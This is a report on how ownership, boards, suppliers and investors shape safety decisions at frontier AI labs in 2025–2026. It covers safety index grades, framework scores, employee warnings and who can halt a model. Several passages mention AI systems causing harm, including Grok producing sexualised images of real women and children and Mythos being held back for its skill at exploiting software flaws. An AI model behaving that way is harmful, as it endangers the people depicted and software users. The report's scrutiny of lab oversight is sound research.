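In February 2025 Google dropped its public commitment not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. In April 2026 it let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose, the terms Anthropic had refused. More than 580 employees signed a letter of protest, and Alex Turner, a safety researcher, resigned (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). A shortage of money cannot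 explain the decision, since Alphabet is far richer than Anthropic.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has since moved closer to DeepMind's daily work. In August 2026, Hassabis stepped down as the lab's chief executive and became its chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over operations and reports directly to Pichai, without the chief executive title, according to Fortune's *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (2026). Engineers told Fortune that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California. A Google spokesperson denied this and said DeepMind would keep its research autonomy.

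Google's Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, leaves decisions about releasing risky models to the company's own governance bodies. Their members work under Pichai, and Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control the company with just over half of the shareholder votes. DeepMind's safety staff therefore have no protected way to take an objection past management.

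Google is better placed to delay a release than OpenAI or Anthropic. Its Gemini 3.5 Pro model missed three release dates in 2026, though engineers blamed weak coding ability rather than safety concerns. Micah Hill-Smith, head of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that Google could do very well in AI without having the best model, whereas winning on models was "pretty existential" for OpenAI and Anthropic. But one engineer described working 60-hour weeks to catch up, so having a rich parent company had not removed the pressure to race.

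### Founders who cannot be outvoted

Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta through shares that carry ten votes each. Elon Musk controls xAI in a similar way through SpaceX, which absorbed it on 2 February 2026, according to Wealth Professional's *SpaceX begins launch sequence with historic IPO filing*. Before SpaceX listed its shares that June, Musk held 85.1 per cent of the votes. investingLive's *SpaceX files for Nasdaq IPO with Musk retaining 85.1% voting control* (2026) adds that SpaceX would remain a "controlled company", which exempts it from some of the stock exchange's rules on independent directors.

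xAI began in 2023 as a public benefit corporation in Nevada. CNBC reported in August 2025, from state records, that it had dropped that status by May 2024. Musk was then suing OpenAI for abandoning its nonprofit mission. xAI made no public announcement, and more than a year passed before the change became widely known. A public benefit purpose gives little protection if the person it is supposed to restrain can remove it.

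In theory, a founder with a secure majority of votes can protect safety from investors. The short-sighted managers Stein describes inflate current earnings partly because they fear a takeover, and nobody can take over Meta or SpaceX against the founder's wishes. But the same majority also stops anyone from correcting a careless founder. One decision at each company suggests which effect is stronger.

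In early 2024, Meta staff were deciding what the company's AI companions could discuss with teenagers. Reuters reported in January 2026 on internal messages that New Mexico's attorney general had filed in court. According to those messages, Zuckerberg wanted looser limits than staff had proposed and rejected parental controls. Meta said the state had picked out misleading extracts. The company suspended teenagers' access to the companions shortly before the case went to trial.

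Around the start of 2026, users of Musk's social network X used xAI's chatbot, Grok, to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. xAI first restricted the feature on X to paying subscribers. Within a week it also blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing, but by then Indonesia and Malaysia had cut off access to Grok and regulators elsewhere had opened investigations. CNN, citing an unnamed source, reported that Musk had long been unhappy with restrictions on the chatbot.

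No investor is known to have asked for either decision, but investors did not stop them, and during the scandal xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion. Founder control seems to have protected the founders' own preferences, which in these cases were for fewer restrictions. These two decisions are a biased sample, though, because both caused public scandals. If Zuckerberg had quietly delayed a model against investors' wishes, outsiders might never have heard of it.

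A voting majority also does not remove investor pressure altogether. In October 2022, after Meta's share price had collapsed, the investor Brad Gerstner published a letter urging the company to cut its payroll costs by at least a fifth. About two weeks later, Meta laid off 11,000 people, 13 per cent of its staff. Zuckerberg could have ignored the letter, but the share price was harder to ignore because Meta pays its engineers partly in shares.

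xAI's position is different because its parent has other income. SpaceX's AI business lost $6.4 billion in 2025 and another $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, while its Starlink satellite service brought in nearly 70 per cent of the company's revenue in 2025, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing*. Musk can therefore keep xAI going through a long delay if he wants to, or through a long race.

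Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, propose a law requiring AI startups to have a safety committee on the board. At a founder-controlled company, such a committee would be useful mainly if the law also stopped the founder from dismissing its members.

### Who sits on whose board

OpenAI and Anthropic had no directors in common in October 2026. Directors whom developers share with their suppliers or investors are harder to count, because some people sit on one company's board while their employer invests in another. The examples below are not a complete list.

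| Person | Tie | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reid Hoffman | Sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI | Until March 2023 |
| Marc Andreessen | On Meta's board; his venture capital firm had invested in OpenAI and the AI developers Mistral and Character AI | December 2023 |
| John Doerr | On Alphabet's board; his venture capital firm, Kleiner Perkins, had invested in Together AI | December 2023 |
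| Hock Tan | Ran the chip company Broadcom and joined Meta's board | February 2024 |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | On OpenAI's board and that of the fund manager BlackRock, whose funds bought into Anthropic | February 2026 |

Sumability's *Silicon Valley Investors Sit on Boards of Competing AI Companies* describes Andreessen's and Doerr's conflicts of interest, and Powered by AI's *With AI, investor loyalty is (almost) dead* describes Ogunlesi's. BlackRock runs many kinds of funds and would probably have bought Anthropic's shares no matter who sat on OpenAI's board.

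Hoffman, Tan and Ogunlesi each sat on both boards (Tan was also a director of Broadcom). Hoffman and Tan linked a developer to its supplier, while Ogunlesi linked OpenAI to an investor in its main rival. The earlier research on interlocks suggests that such people can carry habits between companies, but nobody has shown that any of these five weakened a safety practice.

Section 8 of the Clayton Act bars one person from sitting on the boards of two competitors, and plaintiffs don't have to prove that the shared director did any harm. The statute refers to corporations in general, and *Anticompetitive Directors* (Miles, Lemley and Van Loo, 2025) applies it to private companies as well as listed ones. Fortune (2023) therefore appears to have been wrong when it reported that the rule covers only listed companies, which would have left OpenAI free to share directors with a rival.

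The law has exemptions for small companies and small overlaps. One applies if the sales on which two companies compete are less than 2 per cent of either company's total sales. At a technology company with $300 billion of annual revenue, that could cover up to $6 billion of AI sales, so the exemption is most useful to the largest companies.

Enforcement has been patchy. Among companies for which Miles and colleagues knew at least five directors, 8.1 per cent shared a director with a direct competitor, and the figure for software companies was 10.5 per cent. About 65 per cent of these shared directors led investment funds that had invested in the companies. The figures cover the whole economy rather than AI specifically, and most of the companies are much smaller than the frontier labs.

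A fund can also put a different employee on the board of each of two competitors. Miles and colleagues found that this is even more common, though its legality is uncertain. They want courts to treat both employees as the fund's agents.

BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that American antitrust officials had begun looking at shared directors in AI by April 2024. Microsoft still had a non-voting observer seat on OpenAI's board at the time, according to *The DOJ's A.I. Crackdown* (2024). It gave up the seat that July, saying it was satisfied with the new board's progress, while regulators in the United States and Europe were examining the partnership. Apple had been expected to take a similar seat but did not.

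Microsoft kept some influence over OpenAI after giving up the seat. In January 2025, staff at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had gained some mix of rights to share revenue, be consulted, control some decisions and receive confidential information. The developers also had to spend much of the money they received on their partners' computing services. The staff worried mainly about competition, but a right to be consulted could matter just as much when a lab wants to delay a model.

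### Influence without a board seat

In *Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) counted 18 ties between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and data-centre hosts on 13 November 2026. These were shareholdings and contracts rather than shared directors. The largest suppliers have several kinds of tie.

| Company | Stake in Anthropic | What it supplies | Other ties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | 13.4 per cent | At least $121.3 billion of computing, to 2033 | Up to $10 billion more funding; rival models |
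| Amazon | 14.6 per cent | At least $110 billion of computing, to 2036 | Up to $15 billion more funding; rival models |
| Microsoft | Size undisclosed | At least $44.9 billion of computing, to 2033 | Owns 27 per cent of OpenAI; rival models |
| Broadcom | Bought about $1 billion of shares | Equipment leases of $161.2 billion | Up to $42 billion of loans to pay the rent |
| SpaceX | None known | Up to $120.5 billion of computing, into 2029 | Owns xAI |

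Zinner's account of the listing gives Google's and Amazon's stakes as of that date. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) adds that all three cloud companies also sell Anthropic's models to their own customers and take a fee. Such a supplier profits when Anthropic grows and has little to gain from ruining it.

Seven technology companies bought $26 billion of non-voting stock in a private sale alongside Anthropic's listing. Google paid about $10 billion and the chip maker AMD $2.5 billion. Zinner notes that suppliers have contractual rights over when Anthropic can draw further funding, but that this doesn't show anyone has used those rights as pressure.

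Some of the conditions on suppliers' funding for Anthropic directly reward growth. According to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), Google can defer part of its remaining funding if Anthropic misses revenue targets, and Amazon releases its money in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. No supplier is known to tie funding to completing safety tests.

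According to Rijo, Anthropic can never receive Broadcom's loans in cash, because they exist only to cover the rent on Broadcom's own equipment. The interest rate is 9 per cent a year, or 13 per cent for loans issued while Anthropic is in breach, and the interest is added to the debt instead of falling due each quarter. On $10 billion of loans, the higher rate would mean an extra $400 million in interest a year. Adding the interest to the debt lets Anthropic postpone payment, but it then needs more revenue later.

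OpenAI has similar obligations. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) counts $730.4 billion of signed computing contracts at OpenAI, including about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft, compared with $671.5 billion at Anthropic. It lists $441.7 billion of Anthropic's total as non-cancellable in ordinary circumstances. But most of OpenAI's contracts have no published cancellation terms, so outsiders can't tell how much a long pause would cost.

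### What a six-month delay would cost

Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX are a good example because their main terms are public. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports that Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month in May 2026. Zinner, citing the October prospectus, reports that the monthly payment would reach about $3.1 billion in December, once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity. After the first quarter of 2027, either side can cancel with 90 days' notice.

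Suppose Anthropic plans to use a quarter of this capacity to sell a new model, but the board holds the model back for six months because of a test result on 1 April 2027.

1. **The bill.** Six months of computing costs $18.6 billion, of which the new model's quarter is $4.65 billion. Anthropic owes this whether or not it releases the model, so the bill itself is not a cost of the delay.
2. **The lost sales.** In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent 55 cents on computing and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue. At that rate, the idle quarter would have earned about $8.5 billion. This is the real cost of waiting.
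3. **Other uses.** If customers of older models took up half the idle capacity, the loss would fall to about $4.2 billion. Safety researchers could use the rest.
4. **Cancelling.** Anthropic could give notice at once and stop paying after three months, which would save $9.3 billion. But it would also lose the three-quarters of the capacity that serves its other products, and about $12.7 billion of sales with it.

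The right to cancel is therefore nearly useless for a temporary delay, and Anthropic would do better to keep paying. Its minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft would continue anyway, although they are due only as the suppliers deliver the capacity (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*).

An $8.5 billion loss would not endanger a company that had about $248 billion in cash and investments after its listing. But that figure leaves out customers who switch to a rival and never return. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, stresses that Anthropic's computing bills are fixed for years while its customers can leave at any time. A lab with the same bills and little cash would find it much harder to accept the delay, even if all its directors wanted to.

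SpaceX can also cancel, so Musk has the right to withdraw a large part of a competitor's computing power at three months' notice. SpaceX would then lose $37 billion a year in revenue, about twice what the whole company earned in 2025, based on figures in Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). A threat to cancel is believable only if SpaceX could quickly find another customer, or if Musk cared more about beating Anthropic than about the money.

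### Could shared owners slow the race?

Many investors now own parts of several rival labs. According to Powered by AI, at least a dozen of OpenAI's venture capital backers have also invested in Anthropic. Drecksler, citing the data company PitchBook, counts roughly 300 backers for Anthropic and 230 for OpenAI. Semafor's *AI industry's tight-knit leadership class reinforced* reports that Hassabis was also an early investor in Anthropic.

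Such investors could in principle make the race less intense. If one lab could win $20 billion of business from another by skipping a month of tests, a fund with 2 per cent of the first lab would gain $400 million, but a fund with 2 per cent of both would gain nothing, because its gain and loss would cancel out. The second fund would still bear the extra risk of an accident, so it should prefer that both labs finish their tests.

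There is some evidence that ties between competitors weaken competition. Miles and colleagues cite research linking interlocking boards to higher prices and fewer new products. Those results are bad in most industries, but fewer new AI models might give safety researchers time to catch up. The evidence on investors who own shares in competing companies but have no board seats is much more disputed. Miles and colleagues say that nobody has established how such investors would reduce competition, and a later study of airlines failed to confirm one of the best-known findings.

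The argument is much weaker for suppliers. If two labs each buy an extra $10 billion of computing from the same supplier to keep up with each other, and the supplier's profit margin is 30 per cent, it earns an extra $6 billion. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell computing to Anthropic, and Amazon and Microsoft also supply OpenAI. They may not want either lab to win outright, but they have good reason to want both to keep buying.

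Shared investors also lack the power to slow a lab down. The venture capital firms Menlo Ventures, Lightspeed and Iconiq each own only 1 to 2 per cent of Anthropic, according to Drecksler, and only one outside investor sits on its board. The suppliers' larger stakes carry no general voting rights. An investor who sought more influence by putting one person on both labs' boards would face section 8's restrictions, and an explicit agreement between rivals to delay their products could lead to a separate antitrust case.

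In August 2026, Anthropic declined to follow OpenAI in pausing some of its training. Microsoft, the chip maker Nvidia and many funds owned shares in both companies at the time. Their shared ownership did not lead to a joint pause that summer, if they wanted one at all.

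## Safety ratings, spending and staff testimony compared across companies

Determining whether companies with mission guardians are safer than companies without them requires measures that cover several developers, rather than the history of one lab. The main measures are a set of expert grades and a study of the companies' written safety policies.

### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, has published four editions of a safety index. For the newest, *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June. They considered 37 indicators in six domains. Each domain counts for a sixth of the overall score, although one has four indicators and another has ten. Indicators within a domain have no fixed weights, so each expert decided which mattered most. Scores run from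 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+.

Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got Cs, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. This order fits the idea that guardians help, but governance is part of what the experts graded. One domain covers a company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers, so a lab can earn credit for having a guardian even if the guardian does nothing. The other five letter grades average about 2.5 for Anthropic, 2.1 for OpenAI, 2.0 for Google DeepMind, 1.0 for Meta and 0.5 for xAI. The order is the same, but OpenAI is now barely ahead of Google DeepMind, which has no guardian.

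The institute acknowledges that its focus on documented practices may undervalue safety culture, because culture is hard to measure. Its closest measure is a score out of ten for each company's whistleblowing policy, based on 29 features. Anthropic got 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0, so guardians made almost no difference here. All nine companies scored 0 for tracking whether their whistleblowing systems work, for example by counting cases of retaliation. A good policy doesn't guarantee good treatment. The experts marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and noted complaints of retaliation at Google DeepMind.

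The index partly reflects the institute's own views, since one indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. The experts also depend on what companies choose to reveal, so they can't always tell a careless lab from a secretive one.

### Scores for written promises

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored only documents, namely twelve published safety frameworks in which companies set out how they will handle dangerous capabilities. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave more weight to the more important ones. The criteria form four equally weighted parts: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance.

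Anthropic scored 34 per cent overall and OpenAI 33, compared with a median of 18. For governance alone, Anthropic scored 49, OpenAI 35, xAI 16, Meta 15 and Google DeepMind 12. Anthropic scored 75 for having an executive responsible for its policy, while the other four labs scored 0. OpenAI scored 90 for its board's safety committee and Anthropic 25. A company that matched the best of its peers on every governance criterion would score 75, so most companies could improve a lot by adopting existing practices.

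xAI did surprisingly well on culture. It scored 50 for encouraging employees to think about risk and 75 for protecting those who speak up, where OpenAI scored 25. But xAI's record shows how little a framework score may say about conduct. It had promised to share test results, then released its Grok 4 model without the usual document reporting them. A draft of its framework had set limits on dangerous capabilities. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's limits for hacking in July 2025, and the final version, published that August, left the limits out.

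Scoring labs on their promises can also underrate a careful lab if cautious lawyers keep it from promising much. Meta slightly outscored Google DeepMind in this study, largely because Google DeepMind's framework leaves more to the company's own discretion. The index puts Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta, partly because the index also covers safety research.

### Does the form of governance predict the scores?

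The table below includes scores from the previous edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in December 2025. The framework scores predate Anthropic's 2026 policy.

| Developer | Control and listing, December 2026 | Framework score, 2025 | Index, December 2025 | Index, July 2026 | Commitments dropped or kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Trust elects most directors, founders hold most general votes; listed | 34% | 2.67 | 2.66 | Dropped its promise to pause alone; kept its two limits on military use |
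| OpenAI | Foundation appoints the directors; private | 33% | 2.31 | 2.28 | Let its safeguards depend on rivals' behaviour; kept its promise to California to add a Foundation-only director |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet; listed | 20% | 2.08 | 2.01 | Dropped its pause commitment and Google's pledge on weapons |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg; listed | 21% | 1.10 | 1.32 | Weakened its pause commitment |
| xAI | Elon Musk, through SpaceX; listed | 16% | 1.17 | 0.65 | Dropped its public benefit status and a promise of outside tests of its safeguards |

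The two labs with guardians take the top two places every time. If guardians made no difference, that would happen by luck one time in ten among five companies, and one time in 66 among the twelve in the framework study. A better explanation than luck is that the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic were unusually worried about AI from the start. People like that tend to write detailed safety policies and also to invent unusual boards, so the guardians may be a result of the founders' concern rather than the cause of the safety work.

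A stock market listing made no visible difference. Among the ten companies in the framework study without a guardian, the six that were listed at the time averaged 17 per cent and the four private ones averaged 15 per cent. Avoiding venture capital doesn't guarantee a good grade. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that developed inside a hedge fund, scored 0.47 in the 2026 index. However, Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary promises because their government expects them to follow official rules and standards.

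Changes within one company are better evidence than differences between companies, since the company's founders and history stay the same. Anthropic's index score hardly moved between the two editions, although in those months its trust gained and then lost a majority on the board, and the company dropped its promise to pause. A change of 0.03 in OpenAI's score lowered its grade from C+ to C. Meta's score improved while the same man remained in control. xAI's score fell the most of the five. SpaceX had absorbed xAI in the meantime, but xAI had also, for the first time, failed to return the institute's survey. Its grades fell most for governance and information sharing, the areas where not responding lowers a grade most. The institute had also added two indicators and a reviewer, so small changes in score mean little.

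The retreat from pause commitments spans labs with different forms of governance. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic has a trust, OpenAI a foundation, Google DeepMind a corporate parent and Meta a controlling founder. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios interpreted the retreat as a voluntary system eroding before governments had replaced it.

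Competition between companies explains this pattern better than the make-up of any one board, especially as several of the new policies refer to what competitors do. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, for instance, lets the company justify a release by comparing its risks with those of rivals' models. The same revision replaced the names of three internal safety councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes, whereas Anthropic explained its own changes at length. But the pattern doesn't rule out investor pressure as a cause, because all four companies were also spending enormous sums that they would have to earn back.

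With only five companies, the comparison can't show that any form of governance makes a lab safer, but it does refute the stronger claim that an oversight body will always hold a lab to its promises.

### Spending on safety

A fall in the share of resources that a lab gives to safety would be some of the best evidence that its safety culture is eroding, but no one can calculate that share from the published figures.

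The institute asked each company how many full-time technical staff worked mainly on safety research. Of the five companies that returned the survey, only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number. It reported ten or more, and said its team works on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from bypassing a model's restrictions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams or topics but gave no headcounts.

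The spending figures are mostly for grants to outsiders. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI committed $7.5 million in February 2026 to a fund for independent alignment research, and Google DeepMind gives outside safety researchers $5 million to $15 million a year. OpenAI's grant was about 0.006 per cent of the $122 billion it raised the following month, but this excludes what it spends on its own safety teams. The OpenAI Foundation promised to invest at least $1 billion in the year from March 2026. It listed protection against AI's risks as one main area but did not say how much would go to each area.

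The best-known figure for computing power is still OpenAI's pledge of 20 per cent to its Superalignment team, which OpenAI has never shown it kept. Its estimate of the computing power used by its new monitoring is more informative, but covers only one kind of safety work. The survey also asked about time, specifically the longest continuous access any outside tester had to a model before its release. Both companies that answered chose "more than two weeks".

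The number of published safety papers is easier to compare. The institute's count builds on a list by Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch and covers research relevant to extreme risks.

| Safety papers | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
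| xAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic's output of safety papers nearly tripled in two years while it was raising increasing amounts of money, which is evidence against the simple view that funding crowds out safety research. Google DeepMind's output fell over the same period, although its parent company is very rich. OpenAI published 9 papers in the year after it dissolved the Superalignment team, down from 12, but a drop that small could easily be chance. All three labs grew fast, so even a steady number of papers might be a shrinking share of their work. Labs may also do important safety work that they never publish, and some of the papers they do publish may never affect a release.

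### What employees have said

Employees can see things that no index covers, such as whether managers ignored a warning. But those who speak in public are not a random sample, and each has something to gain or lose.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. They wrote that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight and that special governance structures would not be enough to change this. They asked companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements, to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with directors and regulators, and not to punish people who go public after other routes fail.

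The letter bears on whether money erodes safety culture, and most of its signers had worked under OpenAI's nonprofit board. However, they gave a general judgement and described no decision that an investor had influenced. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Their anonymity is some evidence about the culture there, since the company had only just dropped its threat to take shares from former employees who criticised it.

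Jacob Coxon, who had worked on the early stages of model training at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, two months before its listing. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that he said the labs were racing towards self-improving systems and "gambling with our lives". He had rare experience inside two labs, though a training researcher wouldn't normally see what investors say to directors. People who resign usually forfeit shares they have not yet earned, so leaving probably cost him money, which makes his statement more credible.

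Evan Hubinger stayed at Anthropic, where he leads the team that tests whether its alignment methods fail under stress. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that he put the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Few people are better placed to know whether such a plan exists. He said this shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public, against its commercial interest. He kept his job, which is a point in favour of Anthropic's culture, although the company also benefits from a reputation for candour.

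In November 2026, Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. The report is good evidence that worry had spread beyond a few people, but it gives no count. Both companies also hire people who worry about AI, so more warnings from them than from xAI or Meta don't mean their models are more dangerous. A lab where nobody complains may have hired people who don't worry, or made worried staff too frightened to speak up.

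This testimony shows that some well-informed employees, including some at the two labs with guardians, think their companies are moving too fast, but it doesn't show an investor or director overruling a safety objection.

Anonymous staff surveys would help correct for bias in who chooses to speak. Boeing's 2016 survey was useful because it showed what share of respondents reported undue pressure. The Future of Life Institute's survey goes to the companies, so it records what managers are willing to say. If every lab asked its staff the same few questions each year and published the answers, outsiders could see whether fear of speaking up grew after a board change or funding round.

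### Who can stop a model?

Rosenbacke and colleagues, three of whom work at universities in Sweden and Britain, propose a stricter test of a company's control over its systems. They want to know who inside a company can stop the training or use of a model, as opposed to recommending a stop. An acceptable answer has four parts:

- a named person, not a committee or a job title;
- the date when the arrangement took effect;
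- a number that someone else can check, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge;
- a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation, or an honest admission that nobody has.

| Developer | Named person | Date | Number | Stop used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman or someone he designates; the safety committee can overrule them | Committee's power dates from September 2024 | Two formal delays | Yes, according to the committee's chair, who gave no details |
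| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, under the 2025 policy | Policy from 2023, rewritten in February 2026 | None known | By managers, for its Mythos model; no known use by the board or trust |
| Google DeepMind | None in its framework | None for a stop | None known | No safety stop known |
| Meta | None in its framework; Zuckerberg in practice | None for a stop | None known | Suspended teenagers' access to AI companions before a trial |
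| xAI | None in its framework; Musk in practice | None for a stop | None known | Restricted Grok's image editing after a scandal |

No company passes, but OpenAI comes closest because the chair of its safety committee gave a number under oath. It falls short because the power belongs to a committee rather than a person. Rosenbacke and colleagues would value a count of other delays caused by the committee's questions at least as much, because they think decisions that change after a challenge reveal more than stops do. Frequent stops can mean that a lab has vigilant supervisors or that it catches problems too late.

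Anthropic's managers held its Mythos model back from general release in 2026 because it was so good at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. This restraint was real and probably expensive. But the same managers run the business, so their decision doesn't show what would happen if they wanted to release a model and someone else objected.

Meta and xAI do well on the first part of the test because everyone knows who could stop a model at each company, but that same person also decides whether to release it. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the challenge to come from someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on the decision going through, and neither company's framework provides for such a person.

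Rosenbacke and colleagues could find no lab that had described an outsider with the power to order it to stop. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. Anthropic compares this to bank supervision, but a bank doesn't pay its supervisor, and the supervisor can order the bank to stop.

Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor to Mythos with more safeguards, in June 2026. Within days the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security, according to the Future of Life Institute. The order relied on export controls, which Congress did not design for judging model safety.

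Rosenbacke and colleagues would eventually like each lab to have an internal supervisor who is paid from a shared fund and whom the chief executive cannot dismiss. This would require a contract and later a law. For now, they ask only that each lab record its decisions, name who holds each power, publish how long each new system took to build and to check, and state in advance which checks it must finish before the next big step. These measures would not give away any technology or, in themselves, oblige the lab to slow down.
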